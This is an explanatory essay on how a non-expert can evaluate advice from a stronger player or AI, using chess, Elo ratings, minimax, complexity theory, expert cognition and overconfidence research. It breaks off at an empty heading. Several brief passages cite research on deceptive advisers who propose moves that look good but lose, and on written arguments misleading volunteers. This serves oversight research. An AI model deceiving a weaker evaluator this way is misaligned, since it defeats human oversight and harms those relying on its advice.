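# Judging an AI's plan without the expertise to evaluate it, with chess as the example

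## What it takes to judge a chess plan

People who take advice from someone more skilled often have to accept or reject a plan they cannot check. This has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence (AI), since people now rate and approve the work of systems that may know more about a task than they do. Chess provides a simple example. A beginner playing White must decide whether to follow a much stronger player's advice to capture a pawn right beside Black's king with a knight, even though the king can simply take the knight back.

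Judging a chess plan well requires both a preference over outcomes and a prediction of what the plan will lead to, which are easy to confuse. A beginner would rather win than draw and rather draw than lose, and no grandmaster could improve on that ranking. But the beginner has almost no basis for predicting what the plan will lead to.

### Preference and prediction

A little arithmetic pulls the two apart. Tournament chess scores a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so a player who cares about the score can value a move like this:

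Value of a move = 1 × P(win) + ½ × P(draw) + 0 × P(loss)

The weights of 1, ½ and 0 for a win, draw and loss represent the beginner's preferences, while the probabilities are predictions that change with the move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet move is worth 0.5 to the beginner, and that the knight offer is worth 0.8 if it is sound and 0.2 if Black has a good answer. The beginner should then offer the knight if the chance that the offer is sound exceeds one half. The only hard part is estimating that chance. The beginner can try to do so by reading the board, which takes the skill they lack, or can rely on what is known about the adviser, which is a different kind of evidence with its own problems.

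The beginner's goal, to win this game, is stated correctly, but an adviser who fully shares it may still propose a good move that looks bad to the beginner. This problem differs from the better-known worry that an AI will pursue a badly stated goal. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates that worry with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter.

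A person has competent preferences when their preferences over outcomes are clear and consistent, even if they lack the skill to bring those outcomes about. The phrase comes from Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts on how an AI might learn what people want, where it has a more technical meaning. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they make it a target.) Steiner calls a preference competent when treating the person as an agent who has it predicts their behaviour well across a wide range of situations, without making the model of them too complicated. Someone who reliably acts as if they want two bananas rather than one has a competent preference for two. If the answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which the person heard the arguments, the preference is incompetent, whatever the person says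 about it.

The test is about how predictable people are, not how often they get what they want. The beginner passes it for winning, because an observer who assumes that the beginner wants to win will correctly predict that they will take a free queen and groan when they lose a rook. But on Steiner's definition, the same beginner probably has no competent preference between the knight offer and the quiet move, because a confident argument for either would persuade them until they heard the next one. Steiner uses chess to make nearly this point, imagining a plan from former world champion Garry Kasparov that Steiner could not properly evaluate despite having a competent preference for winning.

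In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the series, Steiner concedes that the notion of competent preferences does not easily capture some of what seems bad in systems that learn from examples labelled by people. One reason is that if people have no settled view of a strange output, it violates no competent preference, even though something may have gone wrong. This matters less in chess, because the game ends and everybody agrees on the result.

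### The chess that the example needs

A position is the arrangement of the pieces on the board and whose turn it is. A line is a possible sequence of moves by both sides from a given position. A ply is one move by one player, so White's move and Black's reply make two plies.

The adviser's suggestion can come from a real opening, the Fried Liver Attack. The first line runs for four plies. White's knight takes the pawn, and Black's king takes the knight. White's queen gives check and, with a bishop's help, attacks a black knight in the centre. Black's king steps into the open to protect that knight, because any other reply loses the knight.

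Beginners learn to count in pawns: a knight or a bishop is worth about three, a rook five, and a queen nine. By that count, White has given up three and gained one, and is two pawns behind. Players call a deliberate loss of material like this a sacrifice, and it is good if White gets enough in exchange. Here White gets an exposed enemy king, which the beginner's count does not include. If Black has a reply that leaves White with too little for the knight, that reply is a refutation of the sacrifice. A beginner who rejects the sacrifice because a knight is worth more than a pawn is applying a sound rule, but that rule does not settle this case.

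The four plies are also only part of a plan, which must specify a move for every situation that may arise, including defences that the adviser never mentioned. The result also depends on who plays those moves, which makes it harder to predict. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, point out that two moves may both lead to positions that are drawn with perfect play, while one leaves the opponent a task that no grandmaster would get wrong and the other sets problems that a human might well fail to solve. Advice can therefore be excellent for a master and poor for a beginner. If the adviser leaves after the sacrifice, the beginner must conduct the attack alone, two pawns down, and may lose a position that a stronger player would win.

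A chess program, or engine, estimates which side stands better and by how much, usually in pawns. Regan (2024) explains in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* that an evaluation of +1.50 means the player to move is figuratively a pawn and a half ahead. The evaluation includes more than material, so an engine may rate the side with fewer pieces as better. Regan notes that the evaluation can also be expressed as the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing, which is the value in the formula above.

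Miller and colleagues recount that chess programs before AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in 2017, combined a search through possible moves with hand-made criteria. These ranged from the beginner's rule that a knight is worth three pawns to finer points such as the value of a rook on an open file. AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and worked out its own criteria by playing against itself. In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, then the strongest engine, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its play struck many chess players as alien. Strong moves may therefore not look strong to people who know the usual rules of thumb, which is a problem for anyone who has to approve moves by how they look.

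### Measuring the skill gap

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number that rises and falls with results. From two ratings one can calculate the expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

E depends only on the difference between the two ratings. With equal ratings, the exponent is zero and E is ½. If the player is rated 400 points above the opponent, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At 800 points, E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The ratio of the two players' expected scores therefore grows tenfold with every 400 points. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in the magazine CHANCE, says the stronger player is ten times more likely to win at a 400-point gap, which is exactly right only if we ignore draws.

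The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a printed table instead of the formula. The table (FIDE, 2023) differs slightly from the formula at larger rating gaps because it is based on a different assumption about how much a player's form varies from game to game.

| Rating gap | Ratio of expected scores | Stronger player's score, by the formula | Stronger player's score, by FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
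| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

FIDE publishes no rating below 1400. By the rating formula, a player rated 1400 can expect to draw about one game in fifty against a master rated 2200 and lose the rest.

*Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) uses 7,674,837 rated games played between January 2016 and April 2023. When White was rated about 2500 and Black about 2300, White won 69.3 per cent of the games, Black won 13.4 per cent and the rest were draws. That gives White a score of 0.78, against 0.76 from the formula. A small surplus is expected because the formula ignores the advantage of moving first. Milvang's earlier analysis of tournaments from 2010 to 2014 found that results departed from FIDE's table, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed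 its rating scale to bring the two back into line. For the 2024 paper, Milvang adjusted the older ratings below 2000 to match the new scale. An error of a few hundredths hardly matters when measuring the gap between an adviser and a beginner.

A rating has meaning only within the group of players whose games produced it, so subtracting a club player's FIDE rating from an engine's rating in computer tournaments does not reliably measure the gap between them. The engine is undoubtedly stronger, though. The Stockfish team describes Stockfish 18 as stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware, and on the best machines it can search more than 500 million positions a second. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 rating points over its predecessor in the team's own tests.

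### Why this matters for AI, and why chess is a useful test

Developers of AI systems rely on human judgement both in training and in use. During training, people rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. Once the system is in use, a person may have to approve an action it proposes, such as a payment or a change to a program, before the results are known. Both arrangements assume that the person can tell good from bad. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumptions behind the dominant approach to alignment, which treats human preferences as an adequate representation of human values and aims systems at those preferences. Chess beginners raise a separate doubt, which would remain even if there were nothing wrong with their preferences, because a rating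 of a move depends on what the rater expects to happen as well as what the rater wants. A chess program trained on beginners' ratings of single moves may well learn to hold on to its knights, and skill that a beginner cannot recognise is of little use to a program that plays whatever a beginner would approve.

Chess is convenient for studying this problem because everyone agrees on the goal. When a player turns down a winning sacrifice, an observer can attribute the refusal to a failure of prediction, because a hidden wish to lose is not a plausible explanation. Ratings measure the skill gap, so experimenters can vary it and observe the effect on the evaluator (the person or weaker AI who has to accept or reject the proposal). They can also use engines to check afterwards whether the advice was good, without relying on the adviser or the evaluator. Outside the endgames with few pieces that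 computers have solved completely, an engine's assessment is an estimate, but a far better one than either party to a human game could make. Miller and colleagues chose chess for similar reasons when they proposed experiments with advisers that may be lying: machines already play it at a superhuman level, so researchers can study advice from a vastly stronger source without waiting for an AI that is stronger at everything.

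Chess is a convenient example because its goal is clear, but that is also the example's main limit. Few real goals come down to three outcomes in an agreed order. Someone who asks an AI to reorganise a company's software wants it to be fast, cheap to run and easy to change, and may not know how much of one to give up for another until a plan requires them to choose. Colleagues may rank the same finished result differently. Even competent preferences can conflict; Steiner's example is a person who wants bacon and also wants to stay slim. A reviewer who rejects such a plan may have misjudged where it leads or may want something else, and others can't tell which from the rejection alone.

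## Why wanting to win does not tell you which move is good

Suppose that neither player ever makes a mistake. The rules of chess alone then determine the value of every move. The beginner knows the rules, and so in a sense has all the information needed to play perfectly, but finds it hard to predict where a move leads because they cannot do the calculation.

### How the game tree fixes the value of a move

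The game tree contains every line of play that can follow from a position, branching at each legal move. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, an early account of how a machine might play, points out that in every position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. This holds because chess has no luck or hidden information and every game must end, since fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move make a draw.

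The minimax rule gives the class of any position, as a score for White:

- If the game is over, the value is the result: 1 for a White win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss.
- If it is White's turn, the value is the highest among the positions that White can reach with one move.
- If it is Black's turn, the value is the lowest among the positions that Black can reach, because Black wants White's score to be low.

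The value of a position is the best result the player to move can reach. The calculation works backwards from finished games to the position on the board. Writers on game theory often credit this method to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1912 work on chess. MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess*, a page on the history of the subject, rejects this attribution and dates the method's first use in a proof to 1953, though Shannon had described the calculation in 1950.

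Shannon imagines a game between two players of unlimited intellect who have the same preferences over results as the beginner. They sit down, draw colours and look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree a draw.

### A better move that looks worse

A small invented tree shows how much the rest of the calculation matters. It is White's turn, and material is equal. White can take a pawn with the queen (move A) or put a knight on a square where a pawn can capture it (move B). Black has two sensible replies to each, and White then has two sensible moves. The last column gives the result with best play after that.

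| White's move | Black's reply | White's next move | Result | White's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: takes a pawn | shuts the queen in | queen goes to the edge | Black takes the queen and wins | 0 |
| A: takes a pawn | shuts the queen in | attacks a rook | Black takes the queen and wins | 0 |
| A: takes a pawn | defends another pawn | queen retreats | White wins with the extra pawn | 1 |
| A: takes a pawn | defends another pawn | starts a hasty attack | draw | ½ |
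| B: offers a knight | takes the knight | queen gives mate | White wins | 1 |
| B: offers a knight | takes the knight | protects the queen | Black wins with the extra knight | 0 |
| B: offers a knight | leaves the knight | knight gives mate | White wins | 1 |
| B: offers a knight | leaves the knight | knight retreats | draw | ½ |

White makes the last choice, so each pair of rows gets the higher of its two scores. These are 0 and 1 after move A, and 1 and 1 after move B. Black chooses before that and picks the lower score after each move, which makes A worth 0 and B worth 1, so White should play B and offer the knight.

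A beginner who instead counts pieces, with a knight worth three points and a queen nine, gets a different answer until they look far enough ahead. The next table shows the results of applying the same minimax rule to the same tree, but stopping after a fixed number of plies and scoring the positions there by material count.

| Plies searched | Move A | Move B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | A |
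| 2 | +1 | −3 | A |
| 3 | +1 | mate | B |
| 4 | −8 | mate | B |

At first, looking one ply further makes the beginner more confident in the wrong move, because the gap between A and B grows from one pawn to four. Move A still looks good after three plies because the queen, though trapped, is still on the board. Shannon warned against counting material at such moments. If White takes a queen and Black is about to take one back, White is a queen ahead for only one ply, so the count is meaningless. He would count only in quiet positions, where no exchange is under way. Miller and colleagues expect a deceptive adviser to seek moves like A, which look good but turn out badly a few moves later.

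### A plan needs an answer to every reply

An adviser who wanted to defend move A could show the beginner a line in which White takes the pawn, Black defends another pawn, the queen retreats and White wins. Every move in that line is legal and White does win at the end of it, but move A still loses because Black does not have to play that way.

*The mate-in-n problem of infinite chess is decidable* (Brumleve, Hamkins and Schlicht, 2012) describes a forced win for White as a move such that, for any reply by Black, White has a further move, and so on until mate. A plan is hard to check because White needs an answer to every possible reply, and a single line of play can show only that a good continuation exists.

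Shannon, using figures from master games, put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30. Take a plan of three White moves, which makes five plies with Black's two replies in between. Someone who has to find the plan by searching everything faces

30 × 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 30^5 = 24,300,000 lines.

Someone who already has the plan can ignore the moves that White will not play. Only Black's two plies branch, which leaves

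30 × 30 = 30^2 = 900 lines.

At one line a second, a person would need 281 days without sleep to do the full search and 15 minutes to do the check. Checking is in this sense much faster than finding, but both times grow exponentially, because for n White moves the search covers 30^(2n−1) lines and the check covers 30^(n−1).

| White moves in the plan | Lines in the whole tree | Lines under a given plan |
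|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.3 million | 900 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^13 | 810,000 |
| 10 | 10^28 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 20 | 4 × 10^57 | 10^28 |

Checking a twenty-move plan takes as much work as searching exhaustively for a ten-move plan, so having the plan roughly doubles the depth a checker can reach. That helps, but a twenty-move plan still has about 10^28 lines to check, which would take Stockfish about 700 billion years at 500 million positions a second.

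The beginner would also have trouble receiving such a plan. Written out in full, the three-move plan contains one first move, 30 second moves and 900 third moves, or 931 instructions. A twenty-move plan would contain more than 10^28. Advisers therefore give a line or two and some general remarks, and the beginner has to trust them on the rest.

A short rule can sometimes replace the long list. Shannon mentions a device that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to play king and rook against a lone king. It forced mate whatever its human opponent did, because a small set of explicit instructions covers that ending. Such rules exist for simple positions, but someone still has to show that they never fail.

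Showing that a stated plan fails is much easier than showing that it works. One line in which White follows the plan and does not win is enough, and a person can play through it in a minute. Debate relies on this asymmetry. Two AIs argue before a weaker judge by following a single line of the game tree.

The beginner may also want to know whether the plan is the best available. No plan can do better than one that forces a win, but most sound plans secure less. Suppose that the adviser's plan secures a draw and, to keep the numbers small, that the game ends after five plies. Checking the 900 lines under the plan proves that White gets at least a draw, but some other first move might still win. To rule that out, the adviser also needs a plan for Black that stops White from winning whatever White tries. Now White's three plies branch and Black's do not, so there are 30^3 = 27,000 lines to check.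 The line in which both sides follow their plans appears in both sets, so the total is 27,899. That is about thirty times as many as for White's plan alone, though still far fewer than the 24.3 million possible lines.

The same holds for comparing two moves. To show that B is better than A in the small tree, one must show both that B wins and how Black beats A. Otherwise, a beginner who would rather take the pawn could answer that A wins too.

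### Why a solved Sudoku is easier to check

The same beginner may be unable to solve a Sudoku but can check a solution without help. Each of the grid's nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9. Anyone who can count can go through these 27 groups, compare the grid with the digits printed at the start, and be certain after a few minutes whether the solution is correct, regardless of who filled it in or whether that person is honest.

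Computer scientists call such a solution a certificate, meaning evidence that lets someone confirm an answer without having to find it. A certificate is short if its length and the time needed to check it grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with its square or cube. Exponential growth, such as doubling with each added unit, eventually exceeds any polynomial. A Sudoku with 25 rows and 25 columns has 625 cells and 75 groups, so the check takes longer, but a person can still finish it in an afternoon.

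Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes NP as the class of problems whose solutions one can recognise in polynomial time, even if they are very hard to find. Sudoku belongs to it, and so does the search for a mathematical proof of limited length, since a reader can check that each line of a proof follows from the earlier ones. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Nearly all researchers assume that P and NP differ, which would mean that solving is sometimes much harder than checking, but nobody has proved it. (Whether checking is easier than making for the kind of work that AI systems do is a separate and disputed question.)

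A completed Sudoku grid is a short certificate that the puzzle has a solution, because the solver has no opponent. To show that White can force a win in chess, one has to show that White has a good move at every turn, whatever Black plays. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) illustrates the difference with a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The first player tries to make the whole formula true, and the second tries to prevent it. Showing one assignment that makes the formula true is easy, but showing that the first player can always succeed means dealing with every choice the second player could make. A single winning line of chess is like one such assignment, because the adviser has chosen the opponent's moves as well.

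### What complexity theory proves about chess

A large game tree does not by itself make a game hard. Fraenkel (2006) makes this point with Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one pile at a time and whoever takes the last match wins. Nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, but a simple rule shows who can win. A player writes the number of matches in each pile in binary, one number below another with the digits aligned. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against good play; otherwise that player can win. With piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches, the binary numbers are 01, 10 and 11. Each column has two ones, so the player to move loses. A beginner can learn this rule in five minutes and use it to check any advice about which move to make in Nim.

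In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no quick rule can determine, for chess on boards of every size, who can force checkmate from a given arrangement of the pieces. The survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes their version of the game, which has a board of n by n squares, one king on each side, and numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens that grow with the board. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. A complete problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any other member, because one can translate every other member into it in polynomial time.

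Zhang (2022) explains how the translation works in *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems*. It starts from another game about formulas, which researchers had already shown to be as hard as any problem in EXPTIME. The players take turns switching one of their own variables between true and false. Each player has a losing formula and loses if their own move makes it true. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built chess positions that imitate this game. Moving a rook within a closed-off cluster of pieces stands for switching a variable. When Black's losing formula becomes true, a route opens for a white queen to reach the black king and give mate. White can force mate exactly when the first player can force a win in the formula game. A method that quickly solved every position on large boards would therefore quickly solve every problem in EXPTIME, which mathematicians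 have proved no polynomial-time method can do.

The result makes it very unlikely that every winning position on these boards has a short certificate, but does not prove it impossible. If they all did, generalised chess would belong to NP, and so would every problem that translates into it, which is all of EXPTIME. NP and EXPTIME would then be the same class, which few researchers believe but nobody has ruled out.

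The difficulty of chess also depends on the rules about long games. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's version has no counterpart to the fifty-move rule, so a game can last for a number of moves that grows exponentially with the size of the board. According to Bläser and Czerner, Storer showed that if a game is drawn after a polynomial number of moves without progress, chess is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They also report Robson's proof that if the rules forbid repeating a position, chess is complete for EXPSPACE, which allows exponential memory.

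| Rule on large boards | Complete for | Quick method to find the winner? | Short certificates for every win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on length | EXPTIME | Impossible | Only if NP = EXPTIME |
| Draw after a long stretch without progress | PSPACE | Only if P = PSPACE | Only if NP = PSPACE |
| No position may repeat | EXPSPACE | Impossible | Impossible |

Storer's version is the closest to tournament chess because both have a drawing rule. In that version, the two impossibility results depend on assumptions that researchers widely accept but have not proved.

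These theorems describe how the work grows as the board grows, so none of them applies to ordinary chess, which is always played on 8 by 8 squares. UC Irvine's *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* lists chess as a finite game and gives EXPTIME-completeness only for the larger boards. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^43 possible positions. A table with the right move for each position would give perfect play by looking up one entry, and although nobody could build it, its size is fixed. The theorems therefore do not rule out that someone will one day find a compact rule for ordinary chess, like the one for Nim. Fraenkel considers this rather unlikely, partly because of the result for larger boards, but he offers that as a judgement, not a proof.

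The theorems are also worst-case results, showing that some positions on large boards are hard, not that most are. Bläser and Czerner quote Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's admission that players would struggle to reach the positions in the Fraenkel–Lichtenstein proof from any reasonable start. Many positions on the ordinary board have certificates that a beginner can check. After the knight offer in the small tree, White has a mating answer to each of Black's two replies, and the beginner can verify both on the board. But a beginner taking advice will often find that the adviser's best move has no certificate they can check.

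### How strong players manage without the whole tree

No human player or machine searches a full game of chess. Shannon estimated about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, which gives 10^120 variations over a 40-move game. He wrote that a machine examining a million variations a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, and his figures work out to about 10^106 years.

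Strong players examine very few of the possible continuations. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed positions to chess masters and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. In one case that Shannon reproduces, the master examined 16 variations, the longest nine plies deep, and considered 44 positions in all. The American master Reuben Fine, whom Shannon quotes, called the idea that masters foresee everything a fantasy. He advised noting the main consequences for two moves and working out forced variations along the way.

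A player who examines only 44 positions must leave out almost every branch, which programmers call pruning. The safest branches to follow are those with forcing moves, such as checks, which leave the opponent few legal replies. If Black has only three replies at each turn instead of 30, a plan of three White moves has 9 lines to examine instead of 900. A plan of twenty moves would still have more than a billion, so forcing moves help only over short stretches. Elsewhere the player has to guess which moves deserve attention. Shannon cautioned that this first selection must not throw out moves that merely look bad, such as one that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it, because these are often very strong. A beginner who refuses on principle to give up a knight prunes such moves.

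Strong players also stop calculating long before mate and judge the position they have reached. Shannon sketched a formula for a machine to do this. It adds up the pieces at their usual values, subtracts half a pawn for each of several pawn weaknesses and adds a tenth of a pawn for each legal move available. He called the formula crude, offered it only as an illustration and noted that almost any chess principle has exceptions. Masters can draw on much more, because they remember hundreds or perhaps thousands of typical situations. One of Shannon's examples is a knight sacrifice on f7, which is also where White gives up a knight in the Fried Liver Attack. A master recognises this type of sacrifice and knows roughly what White tends to get for the knight and which defences to examine first.

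A machine that can search as far as mate does not need to judge undecided positions in a short combination. As Shannon observed, it will give up its queen if the gain comes within the moves it can search. Everyone else has to judge positions that are still undecided, which means estimating the same minimax value that the beginner could not work out for the first move. An adviser can therefore take the beginner through the main line of the Fried Liver, and the beginner will follow every step but still not know who is winning.

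## How judgement depends on skill, and whether explanations help

A master who looks at the position at the end of that line will usually form an opinion within seconds about who is winning, before calculating much. Since about 1940, psychologists have studied what gives strong players this ability. Their work helps determine whether an adviser can make up for the beginner's lack of skill by explaining the move.

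### What strong players see

To find out whether grandmasters play better because they calculate more, Adriaan de Groot asked grandmasters and strong club players to think aloud about the same positions. The grandmasters chose better moves, but they did not examine many more variations or look much further ahead. They mostly spent their time on better moves from the start. In 1981, Neil Charness tested a wider range of club players and found that the stronger ones did search deeper. De Groot may have missed this effect because even his weaker players were good.

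De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The strongest replaced more than nine-tenths of the pieces and the weakest about half, though only four players took part. Chase and Simon (1973) ran a similar test in *Perception in Chess*, with one master, one good club player and one beginner. Each saw positions from real games for five seconds, with about two dozen pieces on the board. At the first attempt the master replaced about 16 pieces, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, so a good general memory could not explain the master's advantage. They argued that strong players remember familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and that recognising a group brings to mind the moves that tend to work there. They estimated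 that a master knows tens of thousands of such groups.

Three people are a small sample on which to base a theory, and part of the result did not hold up. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled 13 studies and found that strong players remember even random positions slightly better than weaker players do.

Holding and Reynolds (1982) raised a more serious objection in *Recall or Evaluation of Chess Positions as Determinants of Chess Skill*. If strong players depend on recognising familiar groups of pieces, they should lose their advantage in positions that contain none. Holding and Reynolds showed players of different strengths random positions for eight seconds, asked them to rebuild each one, and then had them choose a move. The stronger players remembered the positions no better than the weaker ones but still chose better moves, so they must have been working something out about positions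 they had no patterns for.

An engine may well steer the game into positions that no human has met before, but a strong player can still make some sense of them, which helps in judging the engine's advice. A beginner lacks both the strong player's stock of known patterns and the ability to work out an unfamiliar position, and the adviser cannot supply either along with the move.

### Whether weak players know that they are weak

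A beginner who knew the limits of their own judgement could at least give it less weight. Tournament chess is a good place to check whether people know these limits, because every player has a public rating. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, aged 5 to 88. On average, the players had competed in tournaments for 18.8 years and put their own ability 89 Elo points above their actual ratings. By the rating formula, a player who was 89 points stronger than an opponent would expect to score 0.63 points per game against them.

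Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while top-rated players judged themselves fairly accurately. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60 per cent of the players thought their rating was lower than they deserved, four times as many as thought it was too high.

Some of these players may have been right. Ratings lag behind the ability of anyone who is improving quickly, and a run of bad luck can leave a good player with a low rating. Sorting people by a noisy score will therefore make the low scorers look overconfident even if they aren't. But if the ratings had been too low, they should have risen to the levels the players claimed, and a year later only 11.3 per cent of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed.

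An earlier survey had similar results. In *Overconfidence in tournaments*, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) asked chess and poker players to forecast their tournament results. The poker players' forecasts were random guesses with a bias towards doing well. The chess players were also too optimistic, but their guesses were informed. Park and Santos-Pinto also found support for the idea that less skilled players are less aware of their own level.

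The psychologist David Dunning, who helped establish that idea in 1999, explains it by saying that people need expertise to notice that they lack it. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* also describes a later finding by Dunning and Carmen Sanchez that people who know nothing about a subject tend not to be overconfident, but become so after learning a little and stay that way until their skill catches up. On that account, someone who has just learned the rules of chess may take advice more sensibly than someone who has played for a year.

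A weak player who overrates themselves by 89 points should still defer to a master. A player rated 1400 who believes their true level is 1489 would expect about 1.6 points instead of 1 from 100 games against a master rated 2200. Deferring is harder when a single move looks wrong, because the player has to weigh the general difference in ratings against a specific objection that feels convincing. Heck and colleagues measured how players rate themselves, so their study doesn't show what players do in that situation.

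### Looking up at a stronger player

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story from 2025, presents an extreme case of the problem. Mr Humman, a small-town club player, considers himself a top-tier player and puts his odds against a visiting International Master at forty to sixty. Tessa, who is not much of a player herself, looks up the rating required for the title, 2400, and tells him he would need a rating of 2330 to have those odds. Humman replies that no single number could sum up a player like him.

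The weaker player loses to the master, but the game does not change his mind. He had taken the master's early castling for a mistake and did not see that he was losing until he lost his last rook, so he puts the result down to luck. He readily admits that the master moves faster and can play three games at once, because he could watch that happening. But he cannot imagine that the master's moves were better, because he recognised every idea in them. He also does not notice that the master held back for most of the game to make it last longer.

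The story gives a believable account of why a large difference in skill can be hard for the weaker player to see, although it is fiction, not evidence about real players, and Humman is far more deluded than the average tournament player in the survey. Tessa describes skill as a huge collection of small differences, one for each position that might arise, most of which favour the stronger player. A weaker player who compares two moves in one position sees at most one of these differences, and needs skill to tell which player it favours. Game results reflect many of these differences together, so Tessa can be right about the two players without understanding their moves.

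apriiori's published reply, *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, disputes Tessa's account of skill but not the point about Humman's blindness. Different engines give different assessments of many positions, and the same engine may change its assessment if it runs for longer. Strong players also choose moves to suit the opponent. They may prepare an opening that an engine rates 0.3 of a pawn worse if they expect the other side to be unprepared for it, and in a very fast game some will give up half a pawn or more to reach a position they can handle better. apriiori also argues that a move that loses with perfect play can be a better choice than one that wins, if the win depends on a long, difficult line that the player will probably get wrong.

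The best move depends on who has to play on afterwards, as with the beginner left to carry on the attack alone, but this does little to defend Humman. apriiori accepts that ratings and engine evaluations work most of the time, and that almost any measure would show the difference between Humman and the master.

### Moves that surprised the experts

The same thing happens among the strongest human players. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game as an exceptionally strong and novel idea that surprised both Lee and the commentators. This single move is weak evidence that machines have knowledge humans lack, though people often cite it as proof.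 AlphaGo won four of the five games, including this one, which it might well have won with an ordinary move.

A case from chess is easier to check. Schut and colleagues gave a grandmaster a position in which White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first attacks from g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats the bishop to e3. This reaches the grandmaster's position with an extra pawn move for Black, so by the usual principles White has wasted time. But the pawn on h6 weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one of the lines that follow, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six, and then continues developing pieces. White stands better in that line, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

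In another position, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black a chance to reorganise, but it is the only plan AlphaZero found that keeps the advantage.

AlphaZero's chess knowledge overlaps with that of humans. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network, although it had taught itself the game. It differs from humans more in what it prioritizes. The 2023 version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, observes that AlphaZero values material less than humans do, and space and active pieces more. It plays on both sides of the board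 at once, and it doesn't try to win quickly, because nothing in its training rewarded that. Human players often simplify a good position to reduce the risk of a mistake, or complicate an equal one in the hope that the opponent will err. A grandmaster who applies the ordinary principles well will therefore sometimes reject AlphaZero's best move for the same kind of reason that a beginner rejects the knight sacrifice.

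### Trust and accuracy

The obvious remedy is to ask the adviser for reasons. To tell whether the reasons help, we need to know whether people make better decisions with them or just accept more of the advice. As an invented example, suppose an adviser proposes 100 moves to a beginner. The beginner's decision is correct if he accepts a sound move or rejects an unsound one.

| Effect of the explanations | Sound moves accepted | Unsound moves accepted | Correct decisions if 70 moves are sound | Correct decisions if 30 moves are sound |
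|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 54 | 46 |
| They persuade | 90% | 90% | 66 | 34 |
| They help people tell sound from unsound | 90% | 30% | 84 | 76 |

Explanations that merely persuade still improve decisions when most of the advice is sound, in this case from 54 correct to 66. They do harm when most of the advice is unsound, and a beginner cannot tell which is the case. An experiment in which the adviser is always right therefore cannot show whether explanations improve judgement, because people who trusted the adviser blindly would do just as well. The experiment must include bad advice too. Written arguments for chess moves have misled volunteers when some of the advisers were lying.

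*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the aim of explaining AI advice as reducing both undertrust, where people are too sceptical of the AI, and overtrust, where they follow it into a wrong decision. An explanation that raises trust in all advice, whether right or wrong, reduces undertrust but increases overtrust.

### Teaching four grandmasters

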